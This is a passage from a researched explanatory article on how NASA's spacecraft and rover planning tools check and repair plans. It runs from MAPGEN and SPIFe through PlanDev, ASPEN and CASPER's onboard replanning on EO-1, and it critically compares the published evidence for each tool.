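If the model contained a rule that no longer applied, MAPGEN could reject an observation that the rover could safely make, and the TAP would have no way around it. Keeping the plan always consistent made this problem worse, because MAPGEN enforced the model's mistakes as strictly as genuine flight rules. MAPGEN could also accept a plan that broke a rule missing from the model, leaving a simulation or a reviewer to catch the error hours later. Aghevli and colleagues add that the daily cycle left no time to correct the model once people had noticed a discrepancy.

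The Spirit and Opportunity teams could not use the obvious remedy of generating the model from the dictionary, because the dictionary lacked some of the necessary facts. It did not record, for example, that an activity required sole control of the arm or that deploying the arm left it extended. Nobody had thought to include such information when the mission drew up the dictionary. A generated model would also have been less efficient than the handwritten one. The Ames team later used a generated model for Curiosity.

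Generating a model guarantees only that it matches the dictionary. Checking whether the dictionary matches the rover is harder. Aghevli and colleagues tested a generated model by running it on archived plans from Spirit and Opportunity. This is a sensible test, but people had already checked those plans against the rules. A model that is too strict will reject some of them, so the test can catch that error, but it will miss an absent rule because the model will still accept every plan.

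### Trade-off questions and frozen plans

The questions operators most wanted to ask involved all of these gaps, such as which activities to drop, in order of priority, to make room for a longer drive. Priorities alone were not enough to decide this. The scientists used five levels, and one activity at a given level counted for more than any number of activities below it. They could not use this scale to show that two pictures were worth having only as a pair, or that losing three small observations would be worse than losing one slightly more important one.

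The answer also depends on what is blocking the drive. If the drive needs another half hour, the software has to find the activities that are in the way. If it needs energy, removing an activity that runs on surplus noon sunlight does not help, however low that activity's priority. If a rule that the engineers are willing to waive is blocking it, nothing has to be removed. MAPGEN's planner represented timing and priorities, so a direct answer from it would have been reliable only when the drive was short of time.

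Smith describes how software might usefully reply to a scientist who asks what would happen if an activity moved to 4 pm. It could reply that three other activities would also have to move, and that a particular rock would no longer be in direct sunlight when the rover photographed it. To mention the sunlight, the software would need information about the scientists' preference for it.

Bresina and colleagues proposed showing operators several substantively different plans and extending earlier research on planners that accept advice. Smith points out that the plans should differ on what is still uncertain. If scientists have not settled how much a rock is worth compared with a distant hill, one plan could favour the rock and another the hill, and people could react to both.

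Operators also wanted to limit what the software could change. Some wanted to freeze part of the sol, such as a morning that everyone had already agreed on, while the planner worked on the afternoon. Others wanted to freeze certain activities wherever they were. A TAP could pin an activity, but this restricted the planner more than necessary if the only aim was to keep the activity in the plan. Smith gives the example of a scientist who wants to keep activities A, B and C, with A before 4 pm and B before C. The planner may move all three within those limits but may not drop any. In another of his examples, the scientist wants both D and E only if energy is left over after the primary goals, and a planner can follow that instruction only if it can calculate energy itself.

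## Phoenix and Curiosity tools that flag violations and leave the fix to the operator

For the Phoenix lander and the Curiosity rover, NASA built planning tools that let operators violate constraints and then listed the violations. The change grew out of the Spirit and Opportunity mission. During its first 90 days, human-computer interaction specialists from NASA Ames studied how people and software together produced a plan and commands every sol, without focusing on any one program.

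### Complaints from the first 90 days

Operators disliked it when the software moved an activity to repair a timing conflict or a broken flight rule. They often could not tell why it had moved, which Aghevli and colleagues call "very disconcerting". Aghevli's team concluded that operators needed almost complete control over where activities went and had to know the reason for anything the software did.

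Moving the plan between programs caused other delays. Scripts translated it from one program to the next, mostly in one direction, so an operator who found in MAPGEN that an observation had to be changed in an earlier program could not easily send the plan back. Some programs also had different screens for the same small job.

Aghevli and colleagues wanted operators to be able to ignore any change the planner proposed, because the planner could be wrong if engineers had authorised an exception or its model contained an error.

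The published evidence for these findings is thin. Aghevli and colleagues cite Tollinger, McCurdy and colleagues (2004) for the study, but that paper is about how the mission's scientists used collaborative tools. The planning findings come from the 2006 summary, which does not measure how often activities jumped or how much time operators lost to the one-way transfers. In *The design of efficient ground software tools*, McCurdy, Pyrzak and Vera (2006) present MAPGEN as solid technology held back by too little attention to its users. They were arguing for a bigger role for their own profession, but MAPGEN's developers and its critics at JPL reported much the same frustrations, so there is little reason to doubt that operators felt them.

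### One program in place of several

The Ames specialists built a prototype that combined planning and scheduling in one application, and tried it on users before anyone wrote the real software. Ames and JPL then developed Ensemble, a common platform for mission software. Each team contributed its part as a plug-in, and all the plug-ins worked on the same copy of the plan. The planning part was SPIFe, the Scheduling and Planning Interface for Exploration. JPL's part, Maestro, let scientists browse images, pick targets and define observations. Users could switch between SPIFe and Maestro with a click and use them in any order.

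Because the two missions shared software, a change made for Phoenix could break the version for Curiosity. The developers automatically rebuilt and tested every affected product after each change. They also kept mission-specific code separate from the shared code.

### The planner as adviser

In SPIFe, the operator could put an activity anywhere on the timeline. An edit went through these steps:

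1. The operator drags an activity to a new time or changes its settings.
2. SPIFe sends the change to the planning engine, Europa 2, the successor to the engine inside MAPGEN. Europa 2 checks the timing constraints and, if it has a model of the spacecraft, the flight rules.
3. Any violations appear in a list called the Plan Advisor. The timeline marks the activities responsible, which the developers call "culprits".
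4. The operator decides what to do about each violation, if anything.

Aghevli, Bencomo and McCurdy, in *Scheduling and Planning Interface for Exploration (SPIFe)*, describe two ways for an operator to fix violations. For a simple violation, the operator could pick from a menu of common fixes. For conflicts that needed a search, the operator could run the "Fix Violations" command, and Europa 2 would look for new times that removed them. If it could not repair a violation by moving activities, it might take one out of the schedule. SPIFe highlighted each activity that had moved, showed how it had changed, and let the operator undo the whole repair.

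Europa 2 could also suggest adding an activity or a constraint, but it did not add either to the operator's plan on its own. The operator could still drag one activity past another, regardless of the order Europa 2 had picked during a repair. In MAPGEN, hidden ordering decisions got in the way of such moves.

SPIFe kept constrained moves as an option. When an operator turned this mode on, the software refused any move that would create a violation, according to Marquez, Ludowise and colleagues in *Evolving from Planning and Scheduling to Real-Time Operations Support*. They also list commands for swapping two activities (an awkward job in MAPGEN), lining activities up and closing the gaps between them. They write that SPIFe "is not a highly automated planning system", meaning that it did not generate a schedule automatically.

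### One edit in both tools

Suppose a spectrometer measurement runs from 12:00 to 13:30. A picture of the same spot is scheduled for 13:40 and must start within 30 minutes of the end of the measurement. A radio pass is fixed from 14:00 to 14:15, and a flight rule says the spectrometer, but not the camera, must be off during a pass. (The times and the rule are invented.) The scientists now want the measurement to start at 13:00, and the engineers agree to let the spectrometer stay on during this one pass.

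In MAPGEN, the operator drags the measurement later, and once its end passes 13:40, the picture moves too. The measurement can be dragged no later than a 12:30 start, when it ends exactly as the pass begins and the picture has shifted to 14:00. A super-move could place the measurement after the pass, at 14:15 or later, but nobody requested that. The measurement cannot start at 13:00 because the operator cannot tell the planner about the engineers' agreement.

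In SPIFe, with a model that includes the flight rule, the operator places the measurement at 13:00 and it stays there. The measurement now ends at 14:30, and the picture is still at 13:40. The Plan Advisor lists two violations: the picture starts before the measurement ends, and the spectrometer is on during the pass. The operator moves the picture to 14:30, which clears the timing violation, then waives the flight rule and enters the engineers' reason.

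If the operator had run "Fix Violations" before waiving the rule, Europa 2 would have tried to separate the measurement from the pass, perhaps by moving it back to 12:30. The operator would have seen which boxes had moved and could have undone the change.

SPIFe stored the waiver and the reason for it with the plan, so later reviewers could see that someone had accepted the overlap on purpose. Missions could also turn flight rules off entirely through SPIFe's connection to Europa 2.

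### A planner that other programs could call

Ames changed how the planner connected to the rest of the software. In the Remote Agent, an experiment on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, the planner was the central program and called others for specialised information, such as how long an engine burn should last. In Ensemble, the application called the planner, Europa 2, which ran as a separate service. Europa 2 accepted a small set of requests that let a program add or remove activities and constraints, check whether the timing was consistent, get a list of violations or request a repair.

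A planner that flags violations and leaves the fix to the operator is easy to remove. Aghevli and colleagues observe that this made it much easier to get approved, since a mission could try it without designing everything around it. This role also led to uses that nobody had planned. For example, Phoenix scientists kept proposed observations in a to-do list, and the developers realised that Europa 2 could show the earliest time each one could start, given everything already in the plan.

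The service needed a description of the spacecraft to check flight rules, and on Spirit and Opportunity the handwritten description no longer matched the mission's activity dictionary. One way to avoid the problem was to omit the description. Given only each activity's name, type, start, end and timing constraints, Europa 2 can still find timing conflicts, set the limits for a constrained move and suggest repairs, but it cannot detect that two activities both need the arm.

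The other way was to generate the description from the dictionary. The Ames developers found that most of the restrictions in the Spirit and Opportunity model followed a few patterns. They designed a small language for those patterns and worked with the Curiosity mission to put the information into its dictionary from the start. Europa 2 responded significantly faster with the generated model than the old engine had with the handwritten one. Some of the speedup came from the new engine and a narrower set of requests, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the model.

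### Phoenix

Phoenix was a stationary lander that dug into the soil and frost of Mars's northern plains and analysed samples on board. Its operators used a version of Ensemble called the Phoenix Science Interface (PSI), which combined Maestro, SPIFe and several outside engines.

Phoenix did not originally include Europa 2 because money and time were short, managers considered automated planning a risk, and JPL's APCore system already did much of the checking. Ames was building the Europa 2 service for Curiosity anyway, so it demonstrated the service to the Phoenix team, which eventually adopted it, mainly to check and repair timing. This use did not require a model of the lander. According to Aghevli, Bencomo and McCurdy, APCore modelled how the lander collected and transferred data, while another JPL program modelled power and temperature. SPIFe displayed these results next to the timeline.

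JPL later gave a slightly different account. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), a talk about the Perseverance rover, says that PSI used APGEN's scheduler. Both accounts may be right, because the Ames team reported in 2006 that APGEN was also being connected to Ensemble for Phoenix. The people who connected Europa 2 are probably the better source on its role. The 2025 slides also place Europa 2 inside MAPGEN, which actually ran the earlier engine.

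Soon after Phoenix landed on 25 May 2008, NASA reported that the team operating the robotic arm had asked for an extra observation. The Science Plan Integrator, who worked on the combined science plan, added the observation, positioned it and checked it against the resource model within seconds. Later he looked at the predicted temperatures and chose a time of day after the instrument had warmed up and stabilised.

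NASA calls this an improvement on planning at the start of the Spirit and Opportunity mission. It is a single example chosen by the organisation that designed the tool, and NASA gives no timing for the same job in MAPGEN. Nothing was wrong with the observation's first position, so a list of violations would not have led the planner to move it. He moved it because the thermal forecast was on the same screen as the plan.

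### Curiosity: the 2006 plans and the rover in service

In 2006, Ames expected Curiosity to need more automated planning than either earlier mission, because it would carry more instruments and more complicated ones. Europa 2 was meant to find and repair flight rule violations as well as timing conflicts, using a model generated from the activity dictionary. It would also work out when the rover should be awake and when to shut it down to save power. Ames delivered a prototype that year, with surface operations due to begin in 2010.

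When Curiosity landed in 2012, its planning tool was MSLICE (the Mars Science Laboratory Interface). *MSLICE Science Activity Planner for the Mars Science Laboratory Mission* (2009), a short paper written before launch, describes a tool that scientists and engineers would use to search the mission's data, plan the rover's route on images taken from orbit, and develop and check activities.

According to Hazelrig and colleagues, MSLICE was still Curiosity's planning interface as of March 2025, and it had a Plan Advisor created in response to feedback from Spirit and Opportunity. But the team used the features for entering constraints only "occasionally", to convey intent and influence some of the sequencing. Hazelrig and colleagues do not mention automatic repair of flight-rule violations or a planner that chooses the rover's sleep times. This is weak evidence that the 2006 plans were dropped,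 because their slides spend only a few lines on Curiosity and are meant to explain why Perseverance needed something different.

The low use of constraints makes sense for a rover that runs a fixed schedule. If people on the ground choose the final time of every activity, an operator can put a picture after a drive. A constraint requiring that order helps only if somebody later moves the drive. Constraints matter more when software will change the times after the operators have finished the plan, as on Perseverance.

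McCurdy and colleagues had written that future missions would have to plan orders of magnitude more efficiently than Spirit and Opportunity did. According to the slides, Curiosity's operations took 16 hours per planning cycle at landing, shared by two teams, and 7 hours with one team by 2020. That is a large saving but far less than a factor of ten, and the figures cover the whole working day, not just activity planning. The slides do not show how much of the saving came from MSLICE.

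### The cost of allowing a broken plan

MAPGEN's operators almost always had a plan that satisfied every constraint in the model. A plan in SPIFe could still have thirty violations ten minutes before its approval meeting. Someone has to read the list of violations and decide which ones matter. If a serious one gets through, the sequence writers may have started turning the plan into commands before anybody notices.

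False alarms make the list harder to use. Aghevli, Bencomo and McCurdy say that operators accepted many violations, sometimes as one-time exceptions but more often because the model or the constraints were wrong or incomplete. This supports letting operators overrule the software, but it also means that many of the violations the Plan Advisor showed were false. Operators who routinely waive false alarms may waive a real violation out of habit, and recording a reason helps prevent this only if someone reads the reasons.

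The 2006 and 2011 accounts do not include the figures needed to judge how serious this was, such as the number of violations that operators missed or that later checks caught. A fair test would also have to count the observations that MAPGEN wrongly rejected, which would not appear in any list of errors.

The trade seems to have been a good one. The mission needed later checks with either tool, and SPIFe let approvers see authorised exceptions with their explanations. Operators who wanted protection from their own mistakes could switch on constrained moves. However, operators could no longer stop at any point and be sure that the plan obeyed the model.

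NASA also adapted SPIFe into Score, a tool for the people who schedule the International Space Station's crew. Their weekly plans have to fit the needs of the Russian, European and Japanese agencies as well as NASA's.

### Aerie, now called PlanDev

By 2025, NASA's missions used planning tools with different origins. Curiosity's team still used MSLICE. Perseverance's team used COCPIT, which Deliz, Connell and colleagues describe in *COCPIT* as built on Playbook, the SPIFe team's crew-scheduling tool. For missions in general, NASA offered software that began as the replacement for APGEN.

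JPL started work on that replacement in 2018 under the name Aerie and now calls it PlanDev, short for Plan Development Environment. NASA's *AMMOS Product List* (2026), a catalogue of recommended mission software, includes it for planning. Its best-known user is the Europa Clipper mission, which left for Jupiter in October 2024, and NASA's *Introduction* to the software says Clipper is actively using it. Dailis, Ferguson and colleagues (2023), in *Aerie*, explain that Clipper had planned with APGEN for years and switched partly because many instrument teams needed to work on one plan at once, and partly because NASA was going to stop maintaining APGEN.

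PlanDev keeps checking and scheduling apart. A mission writes three different kinds of instruction, which NASA's *Scheduling & Constraints* describes:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| Constraint | Marks the times when a plan breaks a requirement, and does nothing else |
| Scheduling goal | Adds activities to the plan, one goal at a time in order of priority |
| Global condition | Tells the scheduler when it may and may not place activities |

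Dailis and colleagues give the example of a constraint that two instruments sharing a data link must keep their combined rate below a limit. The planner sets out the activities and runs a simulation, which calculates each instrument's data rate over time. When the planner asks for a check, the software highlights in red the parts of the timeline where the combined rate exceeds the limit.

MAPGEN used the same timing constraints to check a plan and to search for one. PlanDev cannot do this because its constraints are tests on the results of a simulation. A test can show that a limit was exceeded at 14:00, but not which activity to move or how far. NASA's documentation calls it "too difficult to respect constraints during scheduling". If the scheduler keeps breaking a constraint, the user is supposed to write a condition that steers it away from the problem.

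The same rule may therefore have to exist in two forms, one for the check and one for the scheduler. MAPGEN's two descriptions of the rover show how such pairs can become inconsistent. If someone tightens the data limit in the constraint but not in the condition, the scheduler will keep producing plans that the check marks in red. If the condition is stricter than the constraint, the scheduler will leave out activities that would have fit, and no warning will appear.

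Mission engineers write PlanDev's models in Java, so a model can calculate pointing, battery charge (which MAPGEN's planner could not represent) or anything else they can program. But the scheduler cannot determine an activity's effects from the code. In the version that Dailis and colleagues describe, it normally inserted each activity, simulated it, and backtracked if the result was impossible. Every activity has a fixed time, so the plan has no ranges of possible times for an operator to explore by dragging. In this respect, planning on Clipper is closer to the old routine with APGEN, except that the scheduler can now choose many of the times.

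Clipper's rules were sometimes too complicated for the simple languages in which Aerie users originally wrote goals and constraints. NASA's documentation now recommends that new users write them as ordinary program code. A goal written this way may place activities without simulating them, which is faster but gives less assurance that the plan is sound. The 2026 catalogue says that PlanDev "generates plans that meet mission constraints", which is best read as a description of the intended result. The documentation leaves people to check whether a plan meets the constraints.

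NASA's *Concept of Operations* describes how a large team might edit a shared plan and fix its violations. Each group copies the main plan, changes its own part and sends the changes back as a request, which the owner of the main plan approves or rejects. Someone periodically simulates the combined plan and checks the constraints, and the groups responsible fix any violations. If the antenna schedule changes just before the deadline, a script can shift the radio sessions, and the operators then check for new violations. They might move activities by hand if there are only a few, or they can delete a batch and have the scheduler place it again if there are many.

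The operators then press a button to turn the plan into commands. A separate program, Sequence Generation, simulates the command sequences and tests them against the flight rules, and another tracks which files people have reviewed and approved. A violation that remains after activity planning can still be caught at this stage, but by then more work depends on the plan.

PlanDev's users also ask why a requested activity is missing, as the TAPs did. Dailis and colleagues write that decisions in space operations have to be traceable, which rules out a black-box scheduler. In 2023 they still wanted to add explanations, beginning with why the scheduler had failed to satisfy a goal and why it had chosen a particular start time.

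## How ASPEN and CASPER repair a plan that has conflicts

ASPEN, which JPL developed in the late 1990s, can hold a plan that breaks constraints, as SPIFe can. In SPIFe, the operator usually decides what to do about each violation, but ASPEN can go through the violations itself, changing the plan until none are left. CASPER does the same aboard a spacecraft while the plan is running, when there may be no operator to ask.

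### Fixed times and timelines

ASPEN picks exact values from the beginning, so every activity has one start time, one end time and one duration, whereas EUROPA kept ranges. Rabideau, Knight and colleagues call this approach "most-committed" in *Iterative Repair Planning for Spacecraft Operations Using the ASPEN System*.

An activity can also reserve what it needs, such as ten watts of power or a camera that is switched on. ASPEN combines these reservations on timelines, each of which tracks one resource or condition through the whole plan. Some resources, such as data storage, stay in use until another activity frees them, whereas electrical power is in use only while an activity runs. A condition's timeline shows its value at each moment, and the model defines which changes are allowed. For example, an instrument might have to go from off to warming before it can be on.

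*A Generalized Timeline Representation, Services, and Interface for Automating Space Mission Operations* (Chien, Johnston and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with EO-1. The satellite's data recorder needed two timelines because it had limits on both the number of files and their total size. The longer an image took, the more space it used, and that space became free only after the satellite had sent the file to the ground and deleted it. The cover on one of EO-1's cameras had its own timeline because it had to be open for a science image and closed for a dark calibration.

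A conflict occurs when a timeline goes over its limit or a condition has the wrong value. ASPEN records when the conflict occurs, which activities contribute to it and which new start times would clear it. Violated timing constraints also count as conflicts, as do gaps in the plan, such as a request that has not yet been broken into steps. A bare list of requests is therefore a plan with many conflicts, so ASPEN can build a plan from scratch with the same procedure it uses to repair one.

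MAPGEN let operators find out how far a picture could move, but they had to run a simulation to check the battery. An ASPEN operator can read the recorder's level at 14:00 from its timeline, but cannot tell from the screen whether a picture scheduled for 10:20 could be taken at 10:25 instead.

ASPEN can calculate which start times would create no new conflicts, including conflicts over the recorder and the battery if the model includes them. The calculation assumes that every other activity stays where it is, whereas EUROPA's ranges allowed the others to shift. Rabideau and colleagues accept this loss of flexibility because keeping a plan flexible can take a lot of computing in large applications. By 2012, according to Chien and colleagues, newer versions of EUROPA combined fixed and flexible times at a basic level.

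### Removing conflicts one at a time

ASPEN's main method is iterative repair, which has roots in work at NASA Ames on preparing the Space Shuttle for launch. *Scheduling and Rescheduling with Iterative Repair* (Zweben, Davis and colleagues, 1992) describes a program that started with a complete schedule that might have flaws and improved it step by step. The program repaired schedules much faster when it used some knowledge of the constraints to choose each repair, but using too much could slow it down, because working out a better repair takes computing time.

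ASPEN's version goes through these steps:

1. Calculate all the timelines and list the conflicts.
2. Choose one conflict.
3. Choose a way to repair it, such as moving, adding or deleting an activity, or changing one of its settings.
4. Choose the activity to change, or the type of activity to add.
5. Choose its new time and any other values it needs.
6. Make the change, recalculate the timelines and list the conflicts again.
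7. Stop if no conflicts are left or the user's time limit has passed. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Most conflicts offer several choices at each step of the repair, so ASPEN uses heuristics, or rules of thumb, to rank the options and discard poor ones. With its built-in heuristics, ASPEN first handles conflicts that require new activities, then overloaded timelines. For most conflicts, it favors moving an activity, then adding one, and it deletes one only a small percentage of the time. When ASPEN needs a new start time, it first looks for one that creates no further conflicts, then for one that creates only a few.

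Users can write their own heuristics and set how often ASPEN follows each one. When it follows none, it chooses at random. Two runs on the same flawed plan can therefore produce different repairs, which could be awkward for an operator who has to explain the result.

ASPEN doesn't keep earlier versions of the plan or a record of the repairs it has tried. This lets it try many changes quickly, but it may repeat one that did not help or never try the combination that works. If time runs out with conflicts left, an operator cannot tell whether the requests are impossible together or ASPEN has missed a solution. TAPs had the same problem when MAPGEN rejected a request. Rabideau and colleagues write that, in their experience, guaranteeing that the search covers every possibility was not worth the extra computing, though they give no measurements.

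ASPEN stops at the first plan it finds without conflicts, and that plan may have dropped an image that a better repair would have kept. JPL later added a similar procedure that scores a plan against the users' preferences and changes the plan to raise its score, but this does not guarantee the best plan either.

### A recorder that is too full

Suppose a satellite's recorder holds 40 units of data. The satellite photographs a volcano at 10:00 and a lake at 10:40, and each image takes up 25 units. At 11:30 it passes a ground station and sends everything down, which empties the recorder. (All the numbers are invented.)

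The timeline starts at 0, rises to 25 after the first image and reaches 50 after the second. It stays there until 11:30, so the recorder is 10 units over its limit for 50 minutes. Both images contribute to the conflict, and moving either one by a few minutes doesn't fix it, because the recorder still has to hold both before the downlink.

| Repair | What it requires | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
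| Move the lake image to the next pass over the lake | Room on the recorder at that time | The image arrives three days late |
| Add a downlink at 10:20 | A second ground station in view | Antenna time and the energy to transmit |
| Delete the lake image | Nothing | The image |

Any of these keeps the recorder at 25 units or less that morning. If the model links an image's size to its length, ASPEN could also shorten the lake image to 15 units and fill the recorder exactly. In *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning*, Tran, Chien and colleagues describe an overfull recorder on EO-1 with the same three options as the table. In their example, CASPER moves an image.

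ASPEN's built-in heuristics would probably make that choice here too, which is sensible for a routine picture of the lake. If the scientists wanted the picture because the ice was breaking up that morning, they would surely rather pay for the antenna. The timeline shows only that the recorder is too full, so someone must either build the value of a prompt picture into the heuristics beforehand or be there to overrule the repair.

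A repair can also create a new conflict. If the recorder already holds 20 units when the satellite next passes the lake three days later, the image brings the total to 45, and ASPEN has another conflict to repair. It might then move the image again, or go back and add the downlink.

### Antarctica: checking without repair

The planners of the Modified Antarctic Mapping Mission used ASPEN but did not want it to repair conflicts. In 2000, the mission used RADARSAT, a Canadian radar satellite, to measure how fast the ice was moving around the edges of Antarctica. Scientists can calculate the speed from two radar images taken from the same viewpoint several days apart. The plan contained 818 acquisitions over 24 days, and the satellite ran it three times.

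A human planner chose the radar passes. Because the radar had 16 beam settings, thousands of overlapping strips of ground were available, and the planner picked among them with a Canadian Space Agency program that did not check operating limits. ASPEN then took over the following work:

- It decided whether the satellite should send each image down immediately or record it, and which ground station should receive it.
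- It added supporting activities, such as starting and stopping the tape recorder and switching beams.
- It calculated how much of each resource the plan used and checked the result against the operating rules. One rule limited the radar to 32 minutes of use per orbit.

JPL wrote a special program for the downlinks. It took the images in turn and gave each one the best available opportunity, backtracking over no more than two orbits when it got stuck. If it still could not downlink all the data, it saved as much as possible and reported the rest as a violation.

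The human planner received a spreadsheet with one row per activity. The last column listed the rules that the activity broke, in the satellite operators' terms rather than ASPEN's. The planner changed the choice of passes and ran ASPEN again. The mission's four drafts and final plan each needed one to four rounds of this.

ASPEN could have searched for repairs, but the planners chose replacement radar passes themselves because that meant judging which view of a glacier was more useful to science. The Ames developers later built a similar arrangement into SPIFe, though ASPEN, unlike SPIFe, also scheduled the downlinks and supporting work.

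Planners could also use ASPEN to answer some of the what-if questions that MAPGEN's users later wanted to ask. For example, when the mission was considering paying for an extra ground station, the planners compared plans generated with and without it and found that they didn't need it. Mission managers used the resource totals to negotiate for time on the satellite, which they shared with commercial customers.

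In their 2012 survey, Chien and colleagues list a sixfold reduction in planning effort. The baseline is the first Antarctic mapping mission, in 1997, whose 18-day plan of 850 acquisitions took more than a workyear to make by hand. The five plans for the second mission took 10 workweeks altogether. Ten weeks is about a fifth of a year, so the factor of six depends on how far the manual effort exceeded a year. The sixfold figure also leaves out the nearly seven workmonths that JPL spent building the planner. Including that work reduces the saving to about a quarter, though another mission of the same kind could have used the planner without JPL having to build it again.

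The two missions were similar in size, which makes this a better comparison than the one between MAPGEN and Mars Pathfinder. However, the second team could learn from the first, and nobody planned the second mission by hand to measure how much that helped. The plan for 2000 also appears to have been better. In 1997, some violations were found only shortly before the mission began, when they were expensive to fix. The satellite's operators found none in the final plan for 2000.

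According to the 2012 survey, ASPEN also cut the staff on call for problems by 75 percent. That figure seems to come from the manager of the 1997 mission, who estimated that one person could have done the work of four with the software. In 2000, nothing went wrong that required the team to use it, so the estimate was not tested.

### Repairing a plan while it runs

ASPEN can take several minutes to repair a plan on the ground because the plan has not started running, but a plan aboard a spacecraft is already running when it needs repair. The older approach was to make a complete plan for the next few days, run it, and start making another before it ended. The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1 worked this way, and its planner needed about four hours to produce a three-day plan. If an activity failed soon after the plan began, the spacecraft might have no valid plan for hours.

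Chien, Knight and colleagues (2000), in *Using Iterative Repair to Improve the Responsiveness of Planning and Scheduling*, built CASPER to plan continuously instead. It always has a current plan, and it runs through a short cycle whenever something changes:

1. It takes in new goals and the latest readings from the spacecraft, such as the space left on the recorder.
2. It projects the plan forward from those readings, which shows whether new conflicts lie ahead.
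3. If there are any, it repairs the plan with the method that ASPEN uses.

The readings matter because activities rarely go exactly as the model predicts. Tran and colleagues report that EO-1's instruments often ran a few seconds longer than planned and took up more of the recorder. In the invented example, suppose the second image takes up only 14 units, so the predicted total on the recorder is 39 units and the plan has no conflict. The volcano image then takes up 27 units instead of 25. CASPER replaces the predicted level with the measured one and projects 41 units at 10:40. The plan now has a conflict, but CASPER has more than half an hour to repair it.

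CASPER commits any activity due to start within a short window from the present. It cannot change a committed activity, because the command may already be on its way. In the 2000 design, the window was several seconds long, and each repair had to finish within it. If the reading of 27 units had arrived two seconds before the second image, CASPER would have had to let the image go ahead and deal with the full recorder afterwards.

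CASPER plans the distant future only in outline because the details would probably change, and it adds detail as each activity approaches. It also ignores minor conflicts until they are close in time.

To test this, Chien and colleagues simulated 80 hours of work by a proposed comet lander, which had to drill for samples, heat them in ovens and transmit the results. Drilling time, power use and data rates varied at random, and each oven had a 50 percent chance of failing. They compared CASPER with a plan made once and never changed, and with a planner that stopped all work after a failure and started again from scratch. The table gives averages for each.

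| Method | Invalid commands | Science goals achieved | Seconds to correct the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plan, never changed | 54.8 | 2.2 | None, as it made no corrections |
| New plan after each failure | 18.0 | 13.7 | 20.1 |
| CASPER | 2.4 | 20.1 | 1.1 |

The figure of 13.7 differs from the 6.7 that Chien and colleagues print. They ran the tests with best-guess estimates and again with pessimistic ones, and every other overall figure is the average of the two results. For the planner that started again, the two results were 16.9 and 10.6, so 6.7 is almost certainly a misprint. CASPER still did clearly better, but by a smaller margin than 6.7 would give. Oddly, CASPER achieved 24.7 goals on average with best-guess estimates, although Chien and colleagues say they submitted 24.

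The pessimistic estimates reduced CASPER's invalid commands from 2.9 to 1.8, but they also reduced its achieved goals from 24.7 to 15.4. They left time and energy unused, which CASPER could not recover because at that stage it replanned only when something went wrong. If drilling finished early, it did not try to schedule another sample. It also could not interrupt an activity halfway through.

During an average run, the simulator updated the plan about 18,000 times, and only 86 of the updates led to conflicts that needed repair. Most updates were small changes in battery level. Checking every reading is practical only because recalculating a timeline with fixed times takes little computation. But the tests ran on a workstation far faster than the computer on EO-1.

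### Fitting the planner onto EO-1

JPL ran CASPER on the processor of EO-1's data recorder, separate from the one that controlled the satellite. The recorder's processor ran about 8 million instructions per second, compared with 2,000 to 3,000 million for an ordinary PC of the time. CASPER shared half of the recorder processor's capacity with the program that carried out its plans and the one that analysed images. CASPER had 40 megabytes of memory for its code and working data.

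The program started at 12 megabytes. Some of the work to shrink it was done for an earlier project, a group of small university satellites called Three Corner Sat, which had only 8 megabytes for code and data together. Tran and colleagues report that the team saved about 3 megabytes by removing parts of ASPEN that the flight did not need, including its other search methods, the connection to its graphical display, unused heuristics and the software for improving plans.

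The developers saved another 3 megabytes by rewriting standard components of the programming language in a simpler form that took up less space but ran more slowly. For example, finding one item among a thousand took about ten steps with the original and could take a thousand with the replacement. Compiler settings helped bring the program down to 5 megabytes.

The team also had to send the software to the satellite, which could receive only about 300 kilobytes a day. The full 9-megabyte package, which included the other new programs, would have taken 30 days. The team compressed it to 1.5 megabytes and added an onboard routine to unpack it, which cut the time to about five days.

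Fitting the plan in memory was a bigger problem than fitting the program. In a typical week, EO-1 made about 100 observations and 50 radio contacts, and each observation expanded into 78 activities. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues (2005) estimate in *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* that a fully detailed plan for a week would have needed about 224 megabytes of working memory, while CASPER had 32.

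To save memory, the team kept the week's plan in outline and planned only the near future in detail. They first intended to detail the next 24 hours, but at 224 megabytes for a week, one day would have taken 32 megabytes and left no room for anything else. This may be why the 2005 paper gives a detailed window of about six hours, which took up about 16 megabytes. CASPER also deleted activities from the plan once they were over, to reuse the memory.

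Planning on EO-1 took tens of minutes, while a repair in the comet tests took about a second, so the committed window presumably had to be much longer than the few seconds of the original design. A separate program on the satellite handled events that needed a response within seconds.

Because the graphical display had been removed, nobody could watch CASPER's timelines during the flight. Ground staff relied mainly on a data packet of at most 248 bytes that CASPER produced about once a minute. Each packet reported the last conflict CASPER chose, the method it used, the activity it changed, and the number of conflicts before and after. The packet also listed readings that differed from the model, such as the free space on the recorder.

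The packet left out the options that CASPER had rejected and the heuristics behind its choice. An engineer could see that moving the lake image had removed a conflict, but not whether CASPER had considered an extra downlink. Log files on board listed the options, but operators had to request the files specially. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues report in *The EO-1 Autonomous Science Agent* that packets from between radio contacts normally took 24 hours to reach the team, or about four hours in an emergency. Engineers could then replay the recorded decisions on a copy of the system on the ground if they could recreate CASPER's starting conditions.

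## How EO-1's controllers directed a satellite that replanned itself

Ground staff often learned only a day later how CASPER had changed a plan, so they could not approve each change in advance the way the rover team did at its approval meeting. They directed EO-1 mostly by deciding beforehand what it should photograph, what the software should look for in the pictures, and how it could respond to a discovery. The software, which JPL called the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, consisted of image-analysis programs, CASPER, and the Spacecraft Command Language (SCL), which turned CASPER's activities into individual commands and checked whether they had worked.

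### A hot volcano on 7 May 2004

One of the first complete runs took place over Mount Erebus, an active volcano in Antarctica. *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One*, by Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, lists the times.

| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:40 | EO-1 photographs Mount Erebus |
| 13:50–14:18 | The software copies the image from the recorder into working memory |
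| 14:18–14:47 | The heat detector finds more activity than before |
| 14:47–15:03 | CASPER schedules a second picture of Erebus and drops one of Stromboli, a volcano in Italy |
| 15:58 | A summary of the detection reaches the ground at the first radio contact |
| 20:10 | EO-1 photographs Erebus again, in daylight |

The satellite had a new plan 55 minutes before anyone on the ground could have heard about the heat.

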